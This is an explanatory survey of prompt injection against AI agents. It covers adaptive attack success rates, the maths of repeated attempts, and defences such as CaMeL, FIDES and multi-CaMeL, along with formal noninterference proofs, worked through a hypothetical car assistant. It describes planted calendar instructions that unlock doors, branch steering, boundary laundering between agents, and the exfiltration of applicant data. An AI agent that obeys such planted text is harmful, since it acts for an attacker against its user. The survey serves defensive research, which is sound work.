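| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
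| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against the two marking defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded on every test.

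The researchers gave their attackers favourable conditions, including large computing budgets. The automated attack on the classifiers also had access to their confidence in each decision. Someone who plants text in a calendar invitation usually gets much less feedback, though they can practise on their own account first.

The study used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, so its percentages do not describe current ones. Its more lasting finding is that a low success rate on fixed attacks is a poor predictor of what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

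Many researchers have yet to act on that finding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on attacks, 14 of which used automated optimisation, and found that existing defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written attack templates. By contrast, the large developers now train against automated attackers and report how attack success rates rise with the number of attempts.

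### Success rates in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from GPT-Red and from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks on agents. The Decoder reports Gray Swan results for Anthropic's models.

| Model | Source of the attacks | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
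| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The improvement is large, but neither test shows how well Astra would resist a skilled person targeting it specifically. Gray Swan chose the 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's test from rounds held earlier in the year, so nobody had tailored them to the new model. GPT-Red is automated, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra, so a different kind of attacker might do better. The two companies' Gray Swan results may also come from different selections of attacks, so it is risky to compare Astra with Opus 5.

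Opus 5 had an even better result as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it would face, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. However, attackers will look for the kinds of attack that the test left out rather than choose at random.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the problem to text that users paste in themselves. Ranking instructions by source gives little protection in this case, because the pasted text is part of the user's own message.

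Success rates also vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that used the coding result to judge the risk of an agent that clicks through websites would greatly underestimate that risk.

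An outside test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, also found that the problem persists. It gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and tests whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other benchmark is known to have broken. The company sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

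### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

An attacker who can send one email can usually send many. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each result is independent of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.1% and the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the result is:

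1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt, *p*, would have to be about 0.001%. An attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts at Astra's rate of 0.21% against GPT-Red, and after 18 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

An earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows that real attempts are not independent. The measured rates below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The predictions apply the formula to the measured rate for one attempt.

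| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Where the model resists one version of an attack, it often resists similar versions for the same reason. If one scenario in 1,000 were always vulnerable and the rest never were, the average success rate would be 0.1%, but an attacker facing a randomly chosen scenario would still have only a 0.1% chance of success after 1,000 attempts. For a given average rate, differences between scenarios always make the formula's prediction too high.

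An attacker who studies each failure can make later attempts more likely to succeed, as the contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues did. Attackers can also refine an attack on their own copy of the assistant and send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's records would then show one attempt, and a success rate measured on attacks that weren't tested beforehand would be a poor guide to its chance of success.

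Correlation also matters when one attacker targets many users of the same model. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding against each of 1,000 users, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, there will usually be between zero and three victims. But if the same text works either on every copy of the assistant or on none, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 users become victims.

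### Why some experts want limits outside the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says developers should plan for the model to fail. The agency's David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants designers to concentrate on ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. He adds that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a suitable use for a language model.

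He also passes on a rule for designing such restrictions. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let the stranger use.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test does not prove that the defence is secure. An attack success rate of 0.21% applies only to the attacks tested, and a new attack could succeed more often.

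Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, also would let the model propose actions but leave authorisation to separate software. That software would refuse an action when it could not determine where the instruction came from.

### The case for relying on the model

One opposing argument is that models are quickly getting better at ignoring planted instructions. In an older benchmark described by Syed and colleagues, planted instructions worked on a GPT-4 agent in about a quarter of cases. GPT-Red succeeded 18 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. In a separate OpenAI test, agents found a message board containing improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra never did. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts is also easier to notice than one who needs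 a few, because failed tool calls can appear in the agent's logs.

Strict separation can also prevent an agent from doing useful work, because many tasks require it to decide what to do from what it reads. For example, it may need to follow a project's configuration file or take one of two steps depending on a search result. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for such tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Many defences had done well on earlier benchmarks by suppressing outside content, which those benchmarks' tasks seldom needed. Some that controlled the agent's actions used up to three times the normal amount of computation or halted complex tasks.

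Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends several layers of defence. It argues that fixed limits alone may not give the right balance between security and usefulness, and that developers can also use classifiers and train the model to resist planted instructions. For example, if a model followed 1% of planted instructions and a classifier missed 10% of attacks, together they would let through 0.1%, assuming the two failed independently.

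Multiplying the classifier's miss rate by the model's is valid only if their mistakes are unrelated. An adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues found such text even when they combined several classifiers. The Forum itself advises against relying on detection alone, and recommends limits on tools and actions that text in the context cannot override. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how many actions these limits should cover.

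### Which actions each argument covers

The average success rate is a reasonable guide when mistakes are minor and someone can undo them. At Astra's measured rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about two successes on average. If each one adds a false calendar entry that takes five minutes to remove, the expected loss is about ten minutes. Even if a better attacker succeeded ten times as often, the expected loss would be under two hours. For actions like this, trained resistance, a classifier and an undo button are probably enough, and strict separation could easily cause more trouble than it prevents.

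The chance of at least one successful attack matters more than the average success rate when a single success would be intolerable, as with a large bank transfer, the deletion of the only copy of a file, or a command to a pump. That chance depends on the best attack anyone can find, which no test has measured. The argument for limits outside the model holds in these cases, and also when the same assistant serves a very large number of people, since even small losses could become serious if one planted text worked on all of them.

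An action counts as reversible only if someone notices it in time. A false memory entry is easy to delete but may influence an agent for months before anyone finds it. Even searching or opening links may count as irreversible, because these actions can leak information that nobody can take back.

Many actions fall between these extremes. The Forum recommends human confirmation for some of them, but warns that users may approve requests without reading them. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require an independent check of high-risk ones.

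Whether the model or the runtime decides when to ask for approval also matters. OpenAI gives Astra its confirmation policy as instructions, so the model has to recognise that an action needs approval. In workplace tests that used ambiguous requests and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes, the policy reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. These figures do not measure successful prompt injection, but they show that a model can fail to ask even when its instructions require it. If the runtime holds every payment until the user approves it, the model cannot skip approval.

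Training a model to resist planted instructions remains useful even when the agent's actions are strictly limited, because the limits have to leave the agent some choices. In the greenhouse, for example, a planted instruction could still influence which permitted temperature the model picks.

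## Designs that separate planning from untrusted content

A runtime monitor checks a tool call after the model has read everything, including any planted text. Several designs act earlier by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. This section gives a hypothetical car assistant the same task under each design to show what each one stops and what it misses.

The owner asks the assistant to read tomorrow's calendar, set the car's departure for 40 minutes before the first appointment, and preheat the cabin. The assistant has a tool for each step. It also has a tool that unlocks the doors, which this task does not need. The first real appointment is at 9:00, so the car should be ready at 8:20.

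### A planted entry in an ordinary assistant

An attacker sends the owner an invitation for the same day. Its description contains a fake note from the owner with an instruction to unlock the doors overnight. In an ordinary agent, this works much like the invitation that made Gemini open the windows. The calendar tool's result puts the note in the model's context, and if the model follows it, it calls the unlock tool as well as the tools for the departure and the preheating.

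The attacker can also do harm without planting an instruction. An ordinary-looking invitation for 5:00 becomes the first appointment of the day, so the assistant sets the departure for 4:20. Warming the cabin for that departure wastes some charge in an electric car. A petrol car that runs its engine to warm the cabin could fill a closed garage with carbon monoxide.

### The dual-model pattern

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent's work between two models. A privileged model, the planner, reads only trusted instructions and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no privileged tools. Ordinary software stores the results in variables, which the planner refers to by name without seeing their contents.

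In the car, the planner calls the calendar tool, and the software stores the events in a variable. The planner then has the quarantined model find the earliest start time, and the software stores it in a second variable. Ordinary code subtracts 40 minutes, and the planner passes the result to the departure and preheating tools.

The doors stay locked even if the quarantined model follows the planted sentence, because that model cannot call the unlock tool and the planner never receives the sentence. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

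The false departure time gets through because 5:00 is a valid time, whether the quarantined model took it from the invitation or followed planted instructions to return it. Separation may even remove a safeguard, since the planner sees only the name of a variable. A model that read the whole calendar might flag a 5:00 appointment as odd and ask the owner about it.

The basic pattern also does not restrict where a value may go. Suppose the owner adds, "Send my location to the person I'm meeting." The planner correctly includes a message in its plan, but the recipient's number comes from the invitation, so the attacker can put their own number there.

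### CaMeL: a fixed program and labelled values

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds controls on where values may go. The planner writes the whole task as a Python program before either model sees any outside data. For the car, the program would have five steps:

1. Fetch tomorrow's events.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the earliest start time.
3. Subtract 40 minutes.
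4. Set the departure to the result.
5. Preheat the cabin for the same time.

A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The start time inherits its labels from the calendar, and the departure time inherits them from the start time. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the tool's policy. A policy on messages could therefore stop the program from sending the car's location to an unauthorized number.

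The policy on the departure tool is harder to choose. If the tool accepts only trusted times, it blocks both the false appointment and the genuine one, because both come from a calendar that strangers can write to. If it accepts times from the calendar, the assistant is useful to its owner, but the attacker can still set a 4:20 departure.

A fixed program can also contain conditions. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to unlock the doors at noon if the calendar shows that a garage is collecting the car. The program then includes a legitimate unlock step, which an attacker can trigger with just a false appointment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduces the term "branch steering" for such attacks.

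*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if it takes only actions in the approved plan. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows or set security-critical values. The false garage appointment breaks only data-flow integrity. CaMeL's fixed program provides control-flow integrity, while data-flow integrity depends on the policies.

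The labels can also fail, because Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in how CaMeL tracks them. Suppose a program sets "unlock" to true, then changes it to false unless the calendar shows a collection. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the calendar shows a collection, the program leaves "unlock" as true, and the variable keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on the calendar.

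Another gap is in the code that restarts a failed program. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret value, depending on whether a policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole value. Inserting an untrusted value into fixed text also makes the value count as trusted. Developers can fix these faults, but the fixes would not protect against false information in the untrusted content, such as a false appointment.

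### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that also labels data but lets the planner work one step at a time, without a complete program in advance. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides only the parts that are less trusted or more confidential than the planner's current context.

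In the car, the planner might receive tomorrow's two events with variable names in place of their titles, descriptions and times. It can still pass a hidden time to the departure tool. A developer can require that the decision to set a departure come from a trusted context but allow the time itself to be untrusted. For the unlock tool, the developer can require every input to be trusted.

The planner can also read a variable's contents, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted. If it reads the attacker's invitation and proposes unlocking the doors, the policy blocks the call. The policy would also block a call to set the departure, so reading the invitation could prevent the assistant from finishing the task.

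To avoid this, FIDES lets the planner ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the planner could ask whether tomorrow includes an appointment away from home and accept only yes or no. A policy may allow the planner to act on that answer, because a single yes or no cannot carry a planted instruction.

The amount of information that an answer can carry depends on the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A time to the nearest minute has 1,440 possible values and carries at most:

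log₂(1440) ≈ 10.5 bits

This is far too little to hold a sentence about the doors, but enough to hold any false departure time. In the garage example, one false "yes" would unlock the car.

### Separate applications and separate agents

IsolateGPT isolates applications from one another. Each application has its own language model and memory, and a central hub passes requests between applications under the user's control. The calendar application can read the planted sentence but has no unlock tool. But the car-control application needs information from the calendar to set the departure time, so the false time can still reach it.

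ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, also restricts how the system plans. It first writes an abstract plan using only trusted information: get the first appointment, calculate the departure time, set it and heat the cabin. It then matches each step to an installed application, checks the planned flow of information and runs the applications behind barriers. A malicious calendar application cannot add an unlock step through its description, because ACE writes the abstract plan before reading that description, but the application can still return the wrong time.

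Separation can fail if one component's output becomes another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and it can happen even if CaMeL protects every agent in the system. Suppose one agent reads a calendar that contains an attacker's sentence, a coordinator summarises the events, and a third agent controls the car. The coordinator includes the summary in its written request to the car agent. The car agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the attacker's sentence and may add an unlock step to its program.

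Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5.2 in a system that sent summaries of job applicants over Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The programs of the database agent and the coordinator did not change, but the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses two channels between agents. One carries a written instruction to the next agent's planner, and the other carries values from tools as hidden variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a value from a tool. In the car example, the instruction would be to set the departure to the supplied time, and the planner would never see the calendar's text.

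The researchers tested this on 949 attacked cases per model, using a version of the AgentDojo benchmark that they had divided among several agents. They used no CaMeL policies, so the results measure only the separation of instructions from data.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
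| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without help, so this test cannot show whether the design makes that model safer. Attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might do better than the benchmark's.

### The cost in usefulness

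AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack settings, along with attacks placed in the data the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on the banking, travel and Slack tasks with five models. It used both the benchmark's fixed attack and an automated attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds, learning only how often each version succeeded. The table shows results for whichever attack worked better.

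| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 26% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 53% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% | 50% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 39% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL cut the average share of tasks completed from 73% to 37%. With GPT-4o-mini, it protected against attacks that otherwise succeeded more than half the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, attacks rarely succeeded even without CaMeL, which removed most of the small measured risk but lowered usefulness by 30 percentage points. That tradeoff could still make sense for an agent that can unlock a car, because a determined attacker could easily go beyond the six rounds of rewriting used to measure the risk.

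Part of the loss in performance comes from having to plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, again without policies. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two models by less than one further point. Stronger models therefore seem to be better at planning in advance.

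Policies cause a separate drop in task completion, which a better model may not reduce. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With policies off, it completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. The sample is small, and each result with policies on has a margin of error of about 27 points, but the drop has a plausible explanation. If a policy forbids paying an account named in an untrusted bill, the agent can't pay that bill, however well it plans.

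The 2025 tests of FIDES with GPT-4o show a similar pattern. Averaged over the four settings, an ordinary planner completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with policies, because hiding untrusted data meant that the policies allowed more of its later tool calls. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner under the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

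No attack got past FIDES's policies, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary planner without them. However, Costa and colleagues labeled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result shows that FIDES can enforce correct labels, but a developer who does not know where attacks will come from may label fields less accurately. The researchers also did not use FIDES's restricted answers, such as yes or no, in this test.

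### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Three requests to the car assistant illustrate their categories:

| Request | What the calendar determines |
|---|---|
| "Set the departure for 8:20." | Nothing |
| "Leave 40 minutes before my first appointment." | A value |
| "Do whatever tomorrow's calendar says the car needs." | The actions |

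A planner can write a complete program for either of the first two requests without seeing the calendar. To do the same for "do whatever the calendar says", it would have to anticipate every possible entry. One entry might require a full battery, another a stop for a passenger, and another an unlocked boot for a delivery.

The planner could include a branch for every tool and let the calendar decide which ones run, but then whoever writes the calendar controls that choice. In tests by Garby and colleagues, a task told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out instructions for any of its tools. With policies off, an attacker could use the file to direct the agent much as they could with an ordinary assistant.

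Most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined had a related cause. The agent learned from a result that it needed another step, but its program didn't include one. In other cases, an agent that could not find records for the requested machine or dates returned records for similar ones, and the coordinator's program used them without detecting the error. The car assistant could make the same mistake if tomorrow's calendar failed to load and the calendar agent returned Thursday's appointments instead.

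The share of tasks affected depends on the setting. Costa and colleagues classed only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right calls or the right answer depend on what the agent reads, compared with more than 40% in banking and Slack. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has more open-ended tasks, and Ma and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed none of them with any model. They did not repeat the test, because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each setting, so the zero score may partly reflect missing policies.

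Newer designs give the agent more freedom after it has read untrusted content. FIDES can have the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of actions. If the list for the car contains only charging, heating and setting a departure, a calendar entry can influence which of those the model chooses but cannot make it unlock the doors. The owner or developer still has to choose the list in advance.

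Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that tests its program in a simulated world, where it can safely learn from mistakes, before running it on real data. While planning, it can also mark certain untrusted values as acceptable for certain uses, such as a calendar time for setting a departure. With its policies always on, Randori completed 75% of banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate with policies. When the researchers removed the ability to accept untrusted values, completion with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

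Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The same kind of attack had succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers said it was not a threat the system was meant to stop. The false appointment in the car is another attack of this kind, in which the program runs correctly on a false value that the user has asked it to use.

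*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that takes almost the opposite approach to the dual-model pattern. The main model reads everything and proposes calls freely. A separate component, which never receives the raw outside text, checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether its values match what the user specified or earlier steps established. An unlock call would fail the second check because the owner never asked for it. The main model can then revise the call once, and the revised call runs without another check.

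Ying and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time and that the design reduced usefulness by an average of 1.45%. That is a far smaller loss than CaMeL's, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers used only hand-written attacks, and on AgentDojo six of their seven attack styles succeeded less than 4% of the time even with no defence. The checker's decisions also depend on what a call means, so it could be wrong about a cleverly chosen one, whereas CaMeL's program contains no unlock step. A 4:20 departure might pass all three checks, since the owner did ask for a departure to be set.

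Another recent system, ROPE, traces each sensitive value to its source and generally accepts it only if that source is the user. In the *AutoDojo* tests, it reduced usefulness by at most 7 points on the three main models. It let through 6.4% of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, more than CaMeL did. Ma and colleagues developed both ROPE and the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing. For the car, such a rule raises the same choice as CaMeL's policies, because a time from the calendar doesn't come from the owner.

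### What existing agents do instead

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems. An operating system treats the programs people run as untrusted. It gives each program separate memory, and a protected core, the kernel, controls which files and devices the program may use. In the comparison, the language model corresponds to an untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, and the context to a kind of memory.

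The four agents studied have different priorities. OpenClaw offers many features, IronClaw emphasises security, Nanobot has a small code base, and NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. The shared context in all four is like operating-system memory that every program can write to.

All four also enforced their file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code might be able to disable the limits too, as with the Jeep's second chip. Several other protections failed in practice, even against attackers with modest abilities.

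A protected environment like NemoClaw's could block the car's unlock tool completely. But if the owner sometimes needs the tool, a model that has read the attacker's invitation would still decide when to use it.

Pirch and colleagues think that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses they found, but that some abilities of current agents are insecure by design. The tests of CaMeL suggest that developers have been slow to separate the context because customers buy general-purpose assistants to handle unexpected requests, which are the requests a fixed program handles worst.

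### What the designs leave uncovered

Jing and colleagues organise agent safety around five boundaries and classify each failure by where isolation first breaks. The designs above focus on the boundary between the agent and its tools, especially on what tools return. Applying the five boundaries to the car reveals several other ways an attacker could get in.

| Boundary | What the designs do | What could still happen in the car |
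|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Trust the user's request | The owner pastes in a stranger's message that contains an instruction |
| Agent and tool | Separate tool results from planning | A malicious tool description persuades the planner to unlock the doors |
| Agent and execution | Fix the plan or check each call | A software change gives an approved call a different effect |
| Agent and agent | Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data in a strict hierarchy | Agents that share a memory pass on planted text |
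| System and environment | Track where data came from | A false appointment sets a 4:20 departure |

CaMeL and FIDES both treat tool descriptions as trusted, so a planner that never reads the calendar can still read a poisoned description of the calendar tool before writing its plan. ACE writes an abstract plan before reading any tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can't influence that plan.

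The execution boundary can fail without any planted text. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that a tool's software can change after the model forms a call but before the call runs. If a call doesn't specify who may see a new repository, version 1.4 of GitHub's connector makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If an operator returns to version 1.3 while such a call is waiting for approval, the call can publish something the user wanted to keep private.

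In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers changed a tool's default recipient while 12 calls were waiting for permission, and all 12 used the new default. In the car, the departure tool might have an optional setting that unlocks the doors when it is time to leave. The assistant omits the setting because the current software treats an omission as "no". If another version treats an omission as "yes", an approved departure will unlock the car even though no model turned that setting on.

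Kim and Kang propose tying each call to the software version that the model saw. Another version could replace it only if the system approved that version when the model formed the call, and if the replacement's effects fit what the call was allowed to do. In a small comparison, their system completed three waiting calls whose effects stayed private and blocked three whose effects would have become public.

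Better separation helps less at the boundary with the environment. A label can show that the 5:00 appointment came from someone outside the owner's contacts, but not whether the appointment is real. The car could use a fixed rule to refuse very early departures, or show the owner the appointment and its sender before accepting one. The owner would probably find this check annoying for an 8:20 departure, but it seems worthwhile for one at 4:20.

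## What has been proved about isolated agents

Benchmarks count the attacks that a design stopped, while a proof can also cover attacks that nobody has tried, provided the real system meets the proof's assumptions. Three sets of theorems from 2026 give different guarantees about agents. All three have computer-checked proofs and draw on a definition of isolation from the 1980s.

### Noninterference

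The computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. It states what a secure system must achieve without prescribing a mechanism. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, applies it to a machine that takes actions from several parties, which he calls domains. Domain u does not interfere with domain v if nothing u does can influence the outputs that v later sees. The machine is secure if this equation always holds:

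output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

Here s₀ is the starting state, α is any sequence of earlier actions, and a is a new action by v. The function run gives the state the machine reaches after a sequence of actions, and output gives what v then observes. Purge deletes every action in α by a domain that is not allowed to influence v.

If the weather connector is not allowed to influence the greenhouse's heating, then rerunning any history of the agent without anything the connector sent must produce the same final heating setting.

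Nobody can test every history, so Rushby proves that three conditions on single steps are enough:

- If two states look the same to v, an action by v produces the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to v, they still look the same to v after the same action.
- An action by a domain that may not influence v leaves v's view unchanged.

Some systems have to let one part influence another, but only along certain routes. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Message bodies must pass through an encryption unit, while headers go through a bypass so that the network can read them. The unencrypted side may affect the network side only through those two components.

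A runtime monitor is meant to sit in a similar position between an agent's model and its tools. A proof of this kind can show that no other route exists, but Rushby notes that specifying what the components on the permitted route must do is a separate problem. For example, the Leaf's gateway stood between the head unit's bus and the car's other buses, but its rules still let diagnostic commands through.

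### Two directions, and why agents need exceptions

The equation can express either confidentiality or integrity. Confidentiality requires that the user's secrets not reach the attacker, so changing the user's account number must not change anything the attacker receives. Integrity requires that the attacker's input not affect protected actions, so changing a stranger's invitation must not change any command to the door locks.

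An agent can meet the confidentiality requirement and fail the integrity requirement. If it has no way to send data out, it cannot leak the account number, but it may still unlock the doors for an attacker. Integrity is therefore usually more important than confidentiality for physical equipment.

Full noninterference would make many agents useless. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its owner's free times. An attacker can also send a request and learn those times, so the assistant violates confidentiality even when it works as intended. The car assistant violates integrity in the same way, because the departure time has to depend on a calendar that strangers can write to.

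The three 2026 results deal with this differently. One keeps noninterference but lets a program make explicit exceptions. Another compares the agent with an imaginary one that never obeys planted instructions. The last lets outside text influence the agent's choices but limits what its actions can do.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues wrote their Randori agent in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language of their own. In it, values have labels for trust and secrecy, much as in CaMeL, and a result also inherits the labels of the conditions that led the program to compute it.

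The conversation with the model also has a label. Once a program sends the model an untrusted email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does any code the model writes in reply. A program can open a separate conversation for the email and then discard that conversation, so a programmer can write a dual-model design in the language instead of relying on a fixed architecture.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference. It takes two inputs that differ only in values an observer may not see, and compares what the observer sees in each case. Models choose their words partly at random, so it compares probabilities instead of single runs. If every run finishes, the probabilities are identical. Otherwise:

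Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

Here μ and ν are the probabilities of the visible outcomes for the two inputs, and Δ measures how far apart they are, from 0 to 1. The terms d(μ) and d(ν) are the chances that a run gives no result, for example because a label check stopped it. If 3% of runs give no result for each input, the probability of any visible outcome can differ between the two inputs by at most 3 percentage points.

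The proof uses modified rules for running programs, under which the computer skips a computation as soon as its label shows that the observer may not see it. The two inputs then give identical probabilities, because the hidden values no longer affect the visible outcomes. Skipping can only make a run more likely to finish, so the original probability of each visible outcome is never higher than under the modified rules. The modified probabilities are therefore a shared upper limit for both original sets, and they add up to at most 1, which limits how much the original sets can differ.

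The theorem covers every program in the language that makes no exceptions, including code that a manipulated model writes during a run. It rules out labelling gaps like those the researchers found in CaMeL.

Developers often prove a theorem about a mathematical description and then write the program separately, which leaves room for mistakes. Garby and colleagues wrote the program that runs the agent in Lean, a language for both software and computer-checked proofs, and proved that it produces outcomes with the probabilities their theorem describes. To their knowledge, no earlier program for running agents had such proofs. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network, and it treats the model as a source of random replies.

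### Why two attacks on Randori succeeded

Randori has a command called "endorse" that marks untrusted values as trusted so that they can be used for certain purposes. The researchers proved that endorsement cannot expose secrets, no matter what the attacker writes or the program endorses. But an endorsed value loses its integrity protection.

This explains the two failures in Randori's AgentDojo banking test. The test combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each combination three times on each of three models, for 1,296 runs. Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same combination of task and attack, in which the agent made a payment based on a file that the attacker had replaced.

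The payment tool rejects untrusted values, but the attacker's details reached it labelled as trusted because the agent had endorsed the file's contents in its plan, before reading them. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack, but they also block genuine payment requests from files. The failures do not contradict the theorem, because endorsement is an exception to it.

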